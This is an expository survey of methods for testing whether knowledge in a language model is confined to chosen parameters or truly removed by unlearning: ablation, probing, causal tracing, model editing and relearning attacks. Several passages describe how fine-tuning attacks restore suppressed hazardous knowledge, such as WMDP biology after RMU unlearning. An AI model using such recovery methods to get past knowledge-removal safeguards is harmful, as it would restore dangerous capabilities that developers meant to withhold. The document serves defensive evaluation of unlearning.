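# Testing whether knowledge or behavior is confined to chosen parameters of a neural network

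## What a claim of localization says and how it can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. A large language model has billions of them. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures prediction error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text and expressed in nats. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in twenty. The gradient specifies how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and each training step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained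 network, usually for a much shorter time.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and contributes the result to the layer's output. Each head and neuron has its own parameters, so a researcher can select one head and a few dozen neurons in every layer and set their parameters to zero. Deleting parameters, usually by zeroing them, is called ablation.

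Ordinary training does not control where in the network a piece of knowledge ends up. An ability is localized when a known set of parameters holds it and the rest of the network does not. Some researchers look for localization in trained networks, while others try to produce it. Gradient routing, for example, masks gradients during training so that chosen data update only chosen parameters.

### What localization is for

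The usual reason to confine knowledge to chosen parameters is that the knowledge is dangerous. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, but neither measure removes the knowledge from the parameters, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards can still use it.

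The obvious remedy is data filtering, which removes the target data (the data that teach the unwanted ability) from the training set and trains the model on the general data that remain. This requires labels for an enormous amount of text, and cheap labels are inaccurate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it removes over 8% of the training data.

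Filtering also produces a single network with fixed abilities, but a vetted biosecurity laboratory may need the virology knowledge that the public version lacks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes training separate networks for different users as a gold standard, but a prohibitively expensive one. If four removable sets of parameters each held one field of knowledge, a single training run would give sixteen versions of the network, because each set could be kept or removed.

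Developers can also try to localize unwanted behavior. If training is likely to teach a model to cheat on tasks that a program grades, for example, they can try to confine the cheating to parameters they plan to delete.

### The two parts of the claim

The designated parameters are the ones meant to hold the ability, and the remaining parameters are all the others. A claim of localization has two parts. The first is that deleting the designated parameters removes the ability. The second is that the remaining parameters hold no more of the ability than a never-trained reference, which is a comparable network trained without the target data.

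Zeroing the chosen parameters and measuring the loss again shows how deletion affects performance. The claim that the remaining parameters don't contain the knowledge or behavior is much harder to test, because testing it means showing that something is absent. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that, unlike in a database, nobody can find a specific piece of information in a model's parameters and delete it. For the same reason, inspecting the parameters can't confirm that the information is missing.

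Deletion can also stop a network from showing an ability while leaving most of what the ability depends on intact. Answering a question about a virus takes several steps, including processing the name, retrieving the relevant facts and putting them into words, and breaking any one of them stops the answer. This is suppression, in which the network still stores the ability but does not show it, as opposed to removal, in which the network no longer stores it.

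The same distinction appears in research on post-hoc unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it stops showing an ability. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that aim at removal from those that aim only at suppression. It concludes that a common family of removal methods is often superficial, since the knowledge can resurface under adversarial prompts or after harmless fine-tuning.

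Localization can also fail through leakage, when target knowledge ends up in the remaining parameters. This can happen because general data overlap with target data, because labels miss some of the target data, or because an ordinarily pretrained network holds target knowledge before anyone designates parameters for it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge out of pretrained networks and into removable "experts", blocks of neurons that the network uses only for some tokens. Deleting those experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so the method needed a separate cleanup step for the knowledge that remained.

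Attribution methods estimate which parameters matter for a given fact, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one to grade a claim of localization is circular. The result shows agreement with the attribution method, and nobody knows whether that method is right. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from three tests. In rough order of strength, they are performance after ablation, probing and relearning attacks.

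### Performance after ablation

The simplest test compares loss or accuracy before and after ablating the chosen parameters, both on the target material and on everything else. If the network still does well on the target material after ablation, it has failed the test, and no further test is needed.

A high loss after ablation is harder to interpret than a low one. Ablation may make the probabilities of a few relevant tokens extremely low, and a single token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of almost 14 nats. The average loss is then high for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues fit one additive correction per vocabulary entry after ablation and only then report the loss.

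More fundamentally, outputs do not determine a network's internal activity. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the last layer of a network multiplies the internal activity *h* by a matrix *W*, and some nonzero vector *z* satisfies *Wz* = 0. Adding *z* to the activity only for target inputs leaves the outputs unchanged, because *W*(*h* + *z*) = *Wh*, but the activity now contains a signal that distinguishes target inputs from all others.

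*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for language models. These models turn scores into probabilities with a formula that cancels any constant added to every score, so activity along a direction that raises all scores equally doesn't affect the output. Under the paper's assumptions, the internal activity can carry any amount of information about a fact while the output carries none of it.

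Boglioni and colleagues show that an unlearning method can score well at forgetting without targeting the parameters that store the information. They planted the personal details of invented people in known parts of the weights of two language models, then applied several unlearning methods. A method called SimNPO was nearly as effective at making the smaller model forget e-mail addresses as a method that was given the true locations. But SimNPO's changes picked out the weights storing the addresses barely better than chance, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method given the locations scored 0.915.

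### Probing

A probe is a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The researcher freezes the ablated network, runs target material through it, records the activity at some layer and trains the probe to recover the right answers from it. If the probe succeeds on material held back from its training, the information may still be in the network.

Probes can detect knowledge that a network's outputs don't show. In an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit stopped a network from producing a planted secret, but a probe still scored a perfect 1.000. After one gradient step on the secret, the network produced it again.

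A high probe score can mislead because the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task with randomly assigned answers, which it can only memorize. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and related controls.

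A low probe score is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that failure of a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point. For example, RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the internal activity on target text toward a random direction, had appeared effective under linear probes that picked among multiple-choice answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that could write free text, the probes recovered a good deal of hazardous biology. In another of their experiments, on news articles, a network treated with a different method gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party, while a probe a few layers earlier produced the correct year, 2005.

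A probe can also miss stored knowledge however good it is, because it reads activity, which reflects only what the parameters compute on the inputs supplied. If ablation has cut the route the network uses to retrieve certain facts, the remaining parameters can still store those facts without producing any activity that a probe could detect.

### Relearning attacks

A relearning attack fine-tunes the reduced network to restore the ability. Relearning speed is the number of examples, tokens or steps the attack needs to reach a set level of performance. Because the attack changes the parameters themselves, it can exploit stored knowledge that does not show up in the network's current activity. Restoring access to that knowledge should take far less training than learning the facts again.

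Suppose a language model trained on the full dataset has a loss of 2.0 nats on virology text, and a reference model with the same architecture, trained without virology, has a loss of 3.0. Two teams each train a network with parameters designated for virology, then delete those parameters. The reduced networks, A and B, both have a loss of 3.0, so they match each other and the reference on the ablation test. Someone then fine-tunes all three on virology text. Network A returns to 2.0 nats after 1 million tokens, while network B and the reference each need 100 million.

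In network A, the designated parameters held little more than the final connection between stored facts and the output. A short round of fine-tuning built a new connection, so the knowledge had only been suppressed. Network B had to learn virology from the text, as the reference did, which is what we would expect if its knowledge had been removed.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) produced a real counterpart of network A. They took a small model trained on English and Korean and fine-tuned it to imitate the outputs of a model trained only on English, until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model,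 so the first imitator's advantage came from the parameters it started with, not from its behavior.

Relearning attacks also have limits, because their results depend on the attacker's budget and settings. Lee and colleagues therefore try several learning rates and keep the most successful attack. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited adversary. With much more data, they would expect partial recovery even from a network trained on filtered data.

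Slow relearning may also mean that the network is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) combines a relearning attack with a measure of how much the model changes internally on general material, because a collapsed model can otherwise be mistaken for one that resists relearning. The attack restored about 27 points of accuracy to a model treated with RMU.

Relearning results can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) reports attacks on image generators in which every unlearned model relearned less than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, and more on faces. Each figure comes from a single run, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a relearning result on one dataset will hold on another.

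### Why the yardstick is a network that never learned

Requiring the remaining parameters to hold no target knowledge at all would be a mistake, as the invented example shows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with no knowledge would spread its probability evenly and score 10.8 nats. The never-trained reference scores 3.0 because virology papers consist largely of ordinary English and general biology. Raising network B's score to 10.8 would mean destroying its knowledge of English. It would also be a mistake to require that B never relearn virology, since the reference learns it too, given 100 million tokens. If a third network needed 300 million, the most likely explanation would be that it was damaged.

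Bogen and colleagues likewise note that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still, through generalization, produce something that resembles Spiderman. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) accordingly counts unlearning as successful when the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the target data.

Yong and colleagues ran all three tests on ten-class image classifiers, comparing several unlearning methods with networks retrained without the target class, airplanes. The tests work the same way even though nothing in these networks was localized. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned on five airplane images until accuracy on the class reached 90%.

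| Network | Accuracy on target class | Probe accuracy on target class | Epochs to relearn | Runs that relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | – | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48 | 7 of 10 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 | 3 of 3 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16 | 2 of 3 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 | 3 of 3 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | not reached | 0 of 3 |

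The retrained network had no airplanes in its training set for this task, yet a linear probe identified 45% of them from its internal activity, where guessing would give 10%. Features that are useful for recognizing birds and ships evidently help somewhat with airplanes. SSD should therefore be compared with this reference network rather than with a standard of zero knowledge, which even the retrained network would fail. SSD's 70% is 25 points above the reference, and this excess, together with its faster relearning, suggests that some knowledge of airplanes remains.

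SCRUB matches the reference on outputs and on the probe, but relearns about ten times as fast. That speed alone is weak evidence of suppression, because SCRUB's accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to zero by the time it relearned, and a network that labels every picture an airplane would get the same result. Amnesiac has the highest probe score of the four unlearned networks, yet it did not recover in any of three runs. A relearning attack is usually the more thorough test, but the probe is still useful.

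Three of the ten retrained networks never reached 90% either. The ten differed only in their random seeds, so the never-trained reference is a range, and a comparison with a single retrained network can be misleading.

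## Facts and concepts traced to neurons or layers after training

Localization would be easiest to use if it arose from ordinary training, because developers could then train a model as usual, find the parameters that hold an unwanted fact and delete only those. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups searched trained language models for such parameters. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and experiments published in 2026 have narrowed the conclusions those results support.

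### Causal tracing

Much of this work builds on causal tracing, a way of finding which parts of a network matter when it recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran each sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", through the network three times. A model that has learned the building's location completes this example with "Seattle".

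1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the sentence and records the internal activity at every layer and every token.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The network loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activity at one layer and one token with its value from the clean run, then lets the network compute the rest.

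The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a layer and token is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large indirect effect means that the activity at that layer and token carries enough information to restore the answer. Repeating the restoration run for every layer and token maps where the fact passes through the network.

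Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the separate contribution of MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

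Causal tracing changes a network's activity, whereas a claim of localization is about its parameters. To connect the two, the same researchers built an editing method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table in which a vector *k* stands for the subject and the product *Wk* supplies its properties. To make the network place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for an output vector *v* that produces the answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *C* describes the vectors that the layer receives from ordinary text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that the new matrix maps *k* exactly to *v* while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible.

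In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was a paraphrase. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Tracing and the choice of layer to edit

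The agreement was between two averages, which can match even if tracing gives no information about any particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore made the comparison fact by fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovered. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a layer that raised it back to 0.46 would score about 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved.

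ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many facts outside that range, but edits within it still succeeded. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME averaged 99% success at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict, and much of the variance that layer choice explains probably comes from the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, on four further editing tasks. Layer choice explained less of the variance there, 58.5% on average across all conditions, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage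 points. In the task closest to deletion, which was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, knowing where tracing had placed the fact barely helped.

Their explanation is that a transformer accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. It also means a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. If an edit at layer 6 overrides a fact stored at layer 18, the network gives the new answer, but the old fact is only suppressed and remains in its parameters.

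Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where activity carries a fact. They also credit it with revealing the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their tests compared whole layers, on short English prompts in two models, and a finer search may do better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which edits individual neurons, reports that edits got worse when the neurons were chosen at random. This is evidence that the choice of neurons matters for editing, but here too, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

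Another defense is that causal tracing finds the wrong stage of recall. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that strongly affect the output from the MLPs that look up a fact and add it to the model's internal activity. Editing the output stage could leave the fact available by another route, so the paper edits the lookup MLPs, which it identifies partly with probes.

There is also some doubt about whether these methods deal with facts at all. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that many individual traces lack the pattern seen in the averages, and that ROME mostly changes an association between particular words. An edited model could name Rome as the capital of Canada, but scores were much lower on tests of whether a change carries over to reversed statements (symmetry) and to synonyms (synonymy). Meng and colleagues had already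 reported that changing the reversed statement requires a second edit. An erased fact could likewise survive in a form that the edit did not target.

### Finding memorized text when the answer is known

None of these studies could check its results against the true locations of the facts, because nobody knew where the models stored them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this by planting information in known neurons for their first benchmark, INJ. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models could not have seen in training. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons, froze everything else, and trained only the chosen neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested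 whether localization methods could identify those neurons.

The second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the models memorized during pretraining. For the two Pythia models, the researchers collected 505 passages in which the model, given 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. For each passage, a localization method chose a small share of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, and the researchers switched those neurons off. If the method is good, the model should lose the ability to reproduce the target passage but still reproduce the other memorized passages.

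The researchers compared five methods. The two best, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on shrinking networks, and learn which small set of neurons is enough to reproduce the passage. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's influence on the output as its activity rises from zero to its normal level. The simplest method, activations, picks the neurons that contribute most to their layer's output. The fifth switches off neurons one at a time, and was not run on the largest model, Pythia-6.9B. The table gives the results for that model when each of the other four methods picked 0.5% of the neurons per layer. In the INJ column, the planted sentence occupied 0.1% of the neurons per layer.

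| Method | Planted neurons found (INJ) | Accuracy lost on target passage (DEL) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (DEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

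Every method did far better than chance, but none was close to accurate enough for deletion. Hard Concrete found 82.3% of the planted neurons when it picked five times as many neurons as the researchers had planted, so about five in six of its picks were wrong. When it could pick only as many as they had planted, it found 46.4%. On naturally memorized text, the model still predicted more than 40% of the target tokens correctly after the chosen neurons were removed, and its memory of unrelated passages got worse.

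In GPT-2 XL, some of this damage fell on passages similar to the target. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also harmed other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible were similarly confused with one another. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method was imprecise or the network uses the same neurons for related passages. If it shares them, no search could find a set that belongs to one passage alone. They also found that removing neurons from many layers erased a passage much more effectively than removing the same number from one layer. The only exception was layer 1, where removal badly damaged the other passages as well. DEL measures only outputs, so it can't show whether a passage was removed or just suppressed.

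Boglioni and colleagues extended the idea of planted information in 2026. They trained on ordinary text alongside the personal details, assigned the details to individual parameters instead of whole neurons, and used the result to grade unlearning methods, which Chang and colleagues had not done. Two of the methods choose where to edit before editing. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, uses causal tracing to choose layers, and MemFlex uses gradients. Neither was more accurate than SimNPO at editing the weights that held the e-mail addresses, and SimNPO was barely better than chance.

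The same experiments give localization some support. When even a simple unlearning method was given the true locations, its deletion of e-mail addresses was the hardest to reverse, though SimNPO did equally well on phone and license numbers. Knowing where data is stored can therefore help delete it, but methods that search for the locations after training mostly fail to find them. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that it may be better to confine memorization of sensitive data to chosen parameters during training.

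However, planted information may not behave like information learned naturally. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe recognized passages that a 70-million-parameter model had memorized during pretraining, but it scored almost exactly at chance on a secret that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. A search method's score on planted facts could therefore overstate or understate how well it would do on facts learned in the usual way.

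### Concepts that return after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed much more of the network, which recovered after retraining. They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in news text. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained each model on the same task.

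The table shows the average F1 score over three runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names the network finds with the share of its answers that are correct. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
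| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all its performance, then regained almost all of it in two epochs of retraining. The location concept also reappeared in a different layer. Before pruning, layer 6, the last, had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to locations, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers. The measure is a ranking within each network, so it shows where the response to locations is relatively strong, but not how much information about locations any layer holds.

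Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" was again among the words that activated it most strongly. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but caution that the link is loose.

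The network seems more likely to have learned the concept again after pruning than to have had a spare copy beforehand. A working spare copy would probably have kept the score above 0.034. The retraining supplied the original labeled task, with about 15,000 sentences in each epoch, so the network had plenty of data to relearn from. It reached 0.915 in two epochs, which is not clearly faster than the first round of fine-tuning, which reached 0.937 in three.

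The study has no control network that was never trained on the labeled task, so it can't settle whether anything from the first fine-tuning survived. A useful control would be the pretrained DistilBERT with the same neurons pruned before any training on the task. If that network also reached 0.915 in two epochs, the recovery would not be evidence that anything had survived. Even this control would have been trained on thousands of place names during pretraining. Most plausibly, the surviving neurons still held general knowledge about places, and the network relearned from the labels how to use it.

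Lo and colleagues also pruned neurons at random, and took this control to show that fast recovery is peculiar to concept neurons. But random pruning hurt DistilGPT2 much more than removing the location neurons did, and the randomly pruned network then gained more in its first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). The neurons that responded most to locations were evidently not the ones that mattered most to its performance. In DistilBERT, the score for all kinds of name fell about as far as the score for locations, so pruning half the neurons had broken the model's ability to recognize names in general, not just locations.

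### A secret that came back within three steps

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the planted secret that returned after one gradient step was in a much smaller network, with about 810,000 parameters. Causal tracing showed that restoring just one of 32 attention heads brought the secret back completely. Editing only that head changed 0.76% of the parameters and cut the secret's probability to about 0.0001.

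The researchers then trained the network on the secret itself and counted the steps until the secret's probability passed 0.9. They did this for edits in four places, including the head's value matrix, which determines what information the head passes on.

| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feedforward block (MLP) | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
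| Embedding | 2 |

None of the edits made the secret meaningfully harder to restore, which fits the probe's perfect score on the edited model. The unedited network already produced the secret with a probability of about 1 but is still listed at two steps, so we can't use a one-step difference between rows to judge which place was better to edit.

More seriously, the table has no row for a network that never learned the secret. The attack trains the network on the string it is supposed to have lost, and a short string may take only a few steps to learn from nothing, so recovery in three steps or fewer is what we would expect from suppression but does not prove it. The probe result for this network is also weak, as the paper acknowledges, because with only one memorized string the probe can score perfectly without detecting anything general about memorization.

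A second version of the network, with nine secrets, fixes the problem with the probe test. The researchers trained the probe on some of the secrets and tested it on one it had not seen. They also trained a reference network on the same openings with endings that changed every time, so it had no fixed secret to store. The probe scored at most 0.661 on the reference network. On the nine-secret network, it still scored 1.000 after MEMIT edited the weights and reduced recall from 0.978 to less than 0.0001. Here the edited network clearly differs internally from one that never learned the material, although both rarely produce it.

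Tracing was also less dependable when the researchers repeated the single-secret experiment with eight different secrets, each in a newly trained network. They selected between 1 and 17 heads to edit in each network. The edit stopped the network from outputting the secret in the four cases where it covered nine or more heads, but failed in the four where it covered fewer. The number of heads may not be the cause, because training length and the strength of the edit also varied.

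Fine-tuning alone did not undo the edit to the single-secret network. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the network on background text that never contained the secret. Over fifty steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a randomly initialized network. In the unedited model, it was 0.99998 after the first step. The quick recoveries in the table therefore depended on showing the network the secret. Larger models have been less robust. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on other people's details, those treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex produced many of the e-mail addresses that unlearning was meant to remove.

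## Unlearned facts that return when other facts are taught

The e-mail addresses that came back when Boglioni and colleagues trained on other people's details can't have come from the new training data, which did not contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a general test on the same principle. An ordinary relearning attack can also teach the model the material from scratch, so judging its result requires a reference model that was never trained on that material. Training such a reference is usually too expensive when the model is large and pretrained. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for one by testing the model on facts that the attack never mentions.

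### Teaching some facts and testing others

The test has four steps.

1. The researcher collects facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, and splits them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. An unlearning method is applied to both groups, and the researcher checks that accuracy has fallen.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T only.
4. The researcher measures accuracy on V.

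Suppose T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980 and V includes the accession of Juan Carlos I as king of Spain in 1975. If retraining the model on the Pac-Man date also lets it date the accession, the accession date must still have been in its parameters. Training on T can restore that date because the same procedure suppressed both, and undoing the suppression for one may undo it for the other. If unlearning had removed the accession date, the model would answer a four-option question about it correctly 25% of the time, so this chance rate serves as the baseline in place of the never-trained reference.

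Deeb and Roger also define removal formally. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the trained parameters and *U*(*θ*) the parameters after unlearning. Removal is complete when *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, after complete removal, nothing in the parameters would show whether the World Health Organization's true founding date, as given in the training text, was 1948 or 1949. Nobody can compute *I* for a real model, but accuracy on V gives an indirect estimate. High accuracy means *I* must be high, but accuracy near chance only makes it likely that *I* is low.

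Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the four datasets below. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. For each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with T and V drawn from different groups of subjects | Pretraining |
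| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, filtered for overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict target text worse while still predicting general text well. The second method trains the model on wrong answers, such as false dates. The third, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on target text. All three used plain sentences, whereas the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on general questions fell by no more than 5%.

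### What came back

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format could raise both models' accuracy.

On the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. On Years, accuracy on V after the attack was still high even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on general questions dropped to 25%.

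The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much returns, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance. Deeb and Roger also chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy on V itself, which raises scores slightly.

On Random Birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods' rates stayed below 35%. A model that had lost every birthday would have a recovery rate of at least 25% by guessing, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, a method tested only on planted facts will look more thorough than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

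Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack can recover hidden birthdays, using a model in which the birthdays were certainly still stored. They trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays, until accuracy reached 98%, then froze that half and ran gradient difference on the second half. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other random birthdays, so that it had to hide particular people's dates and not the whole topic. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. Fine-tuning on T then raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%. Because the attack can recover hidden birthdays, the low recovery rates are better evidence of removal.

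Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test can still miss stored facts. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing the suppression of one would not restore the others, and V could stay hidden while still being stored. The test also works only for separate facts, because an ability such as programming can't easily be split into two parts so that training on one teaches nothing about the other.

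### Whether the held-out facts can be guessed

The argument fails if T gives away the answers to V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this can happen. They used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a language model released before the benchmark existed. After they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, it did significantly better on held-out questions, which they say are about different people. The model had never seen the facts behind those questions, so the two sets must share patterns that help with guessing. For example, the right option may tend to be the most detailed one.

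As a direct control for Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above what chance would give for the best of many settings, so fine-tuning on T teaches the model almost nothing about V.

For WMDP, they removed questions that tested a shared skill and pairs whose wording was too similar, then checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. The filter cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785. For MMLU, they relied on T and V covering different subjects.

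None of this fully replaces the birthday control, which isn't available for the other datasets because no comparable Llama model exists that never read about the 20th century. The Years dataset is probably the most affected, since a model that had lost the date of Juan Carlos's accession might still know that Franco died in 1975 and work out the answer. Recovery would then show that the date can still be inferred from what the parameters store, but not that they store it as a separate fact. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to keep the information from an attacker.

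Small overlaps in the data can change the conclusion. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the information unlearned through gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

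Still, guessing is a poor explanation for the largest recoveries. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on five examples from outside the target data. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

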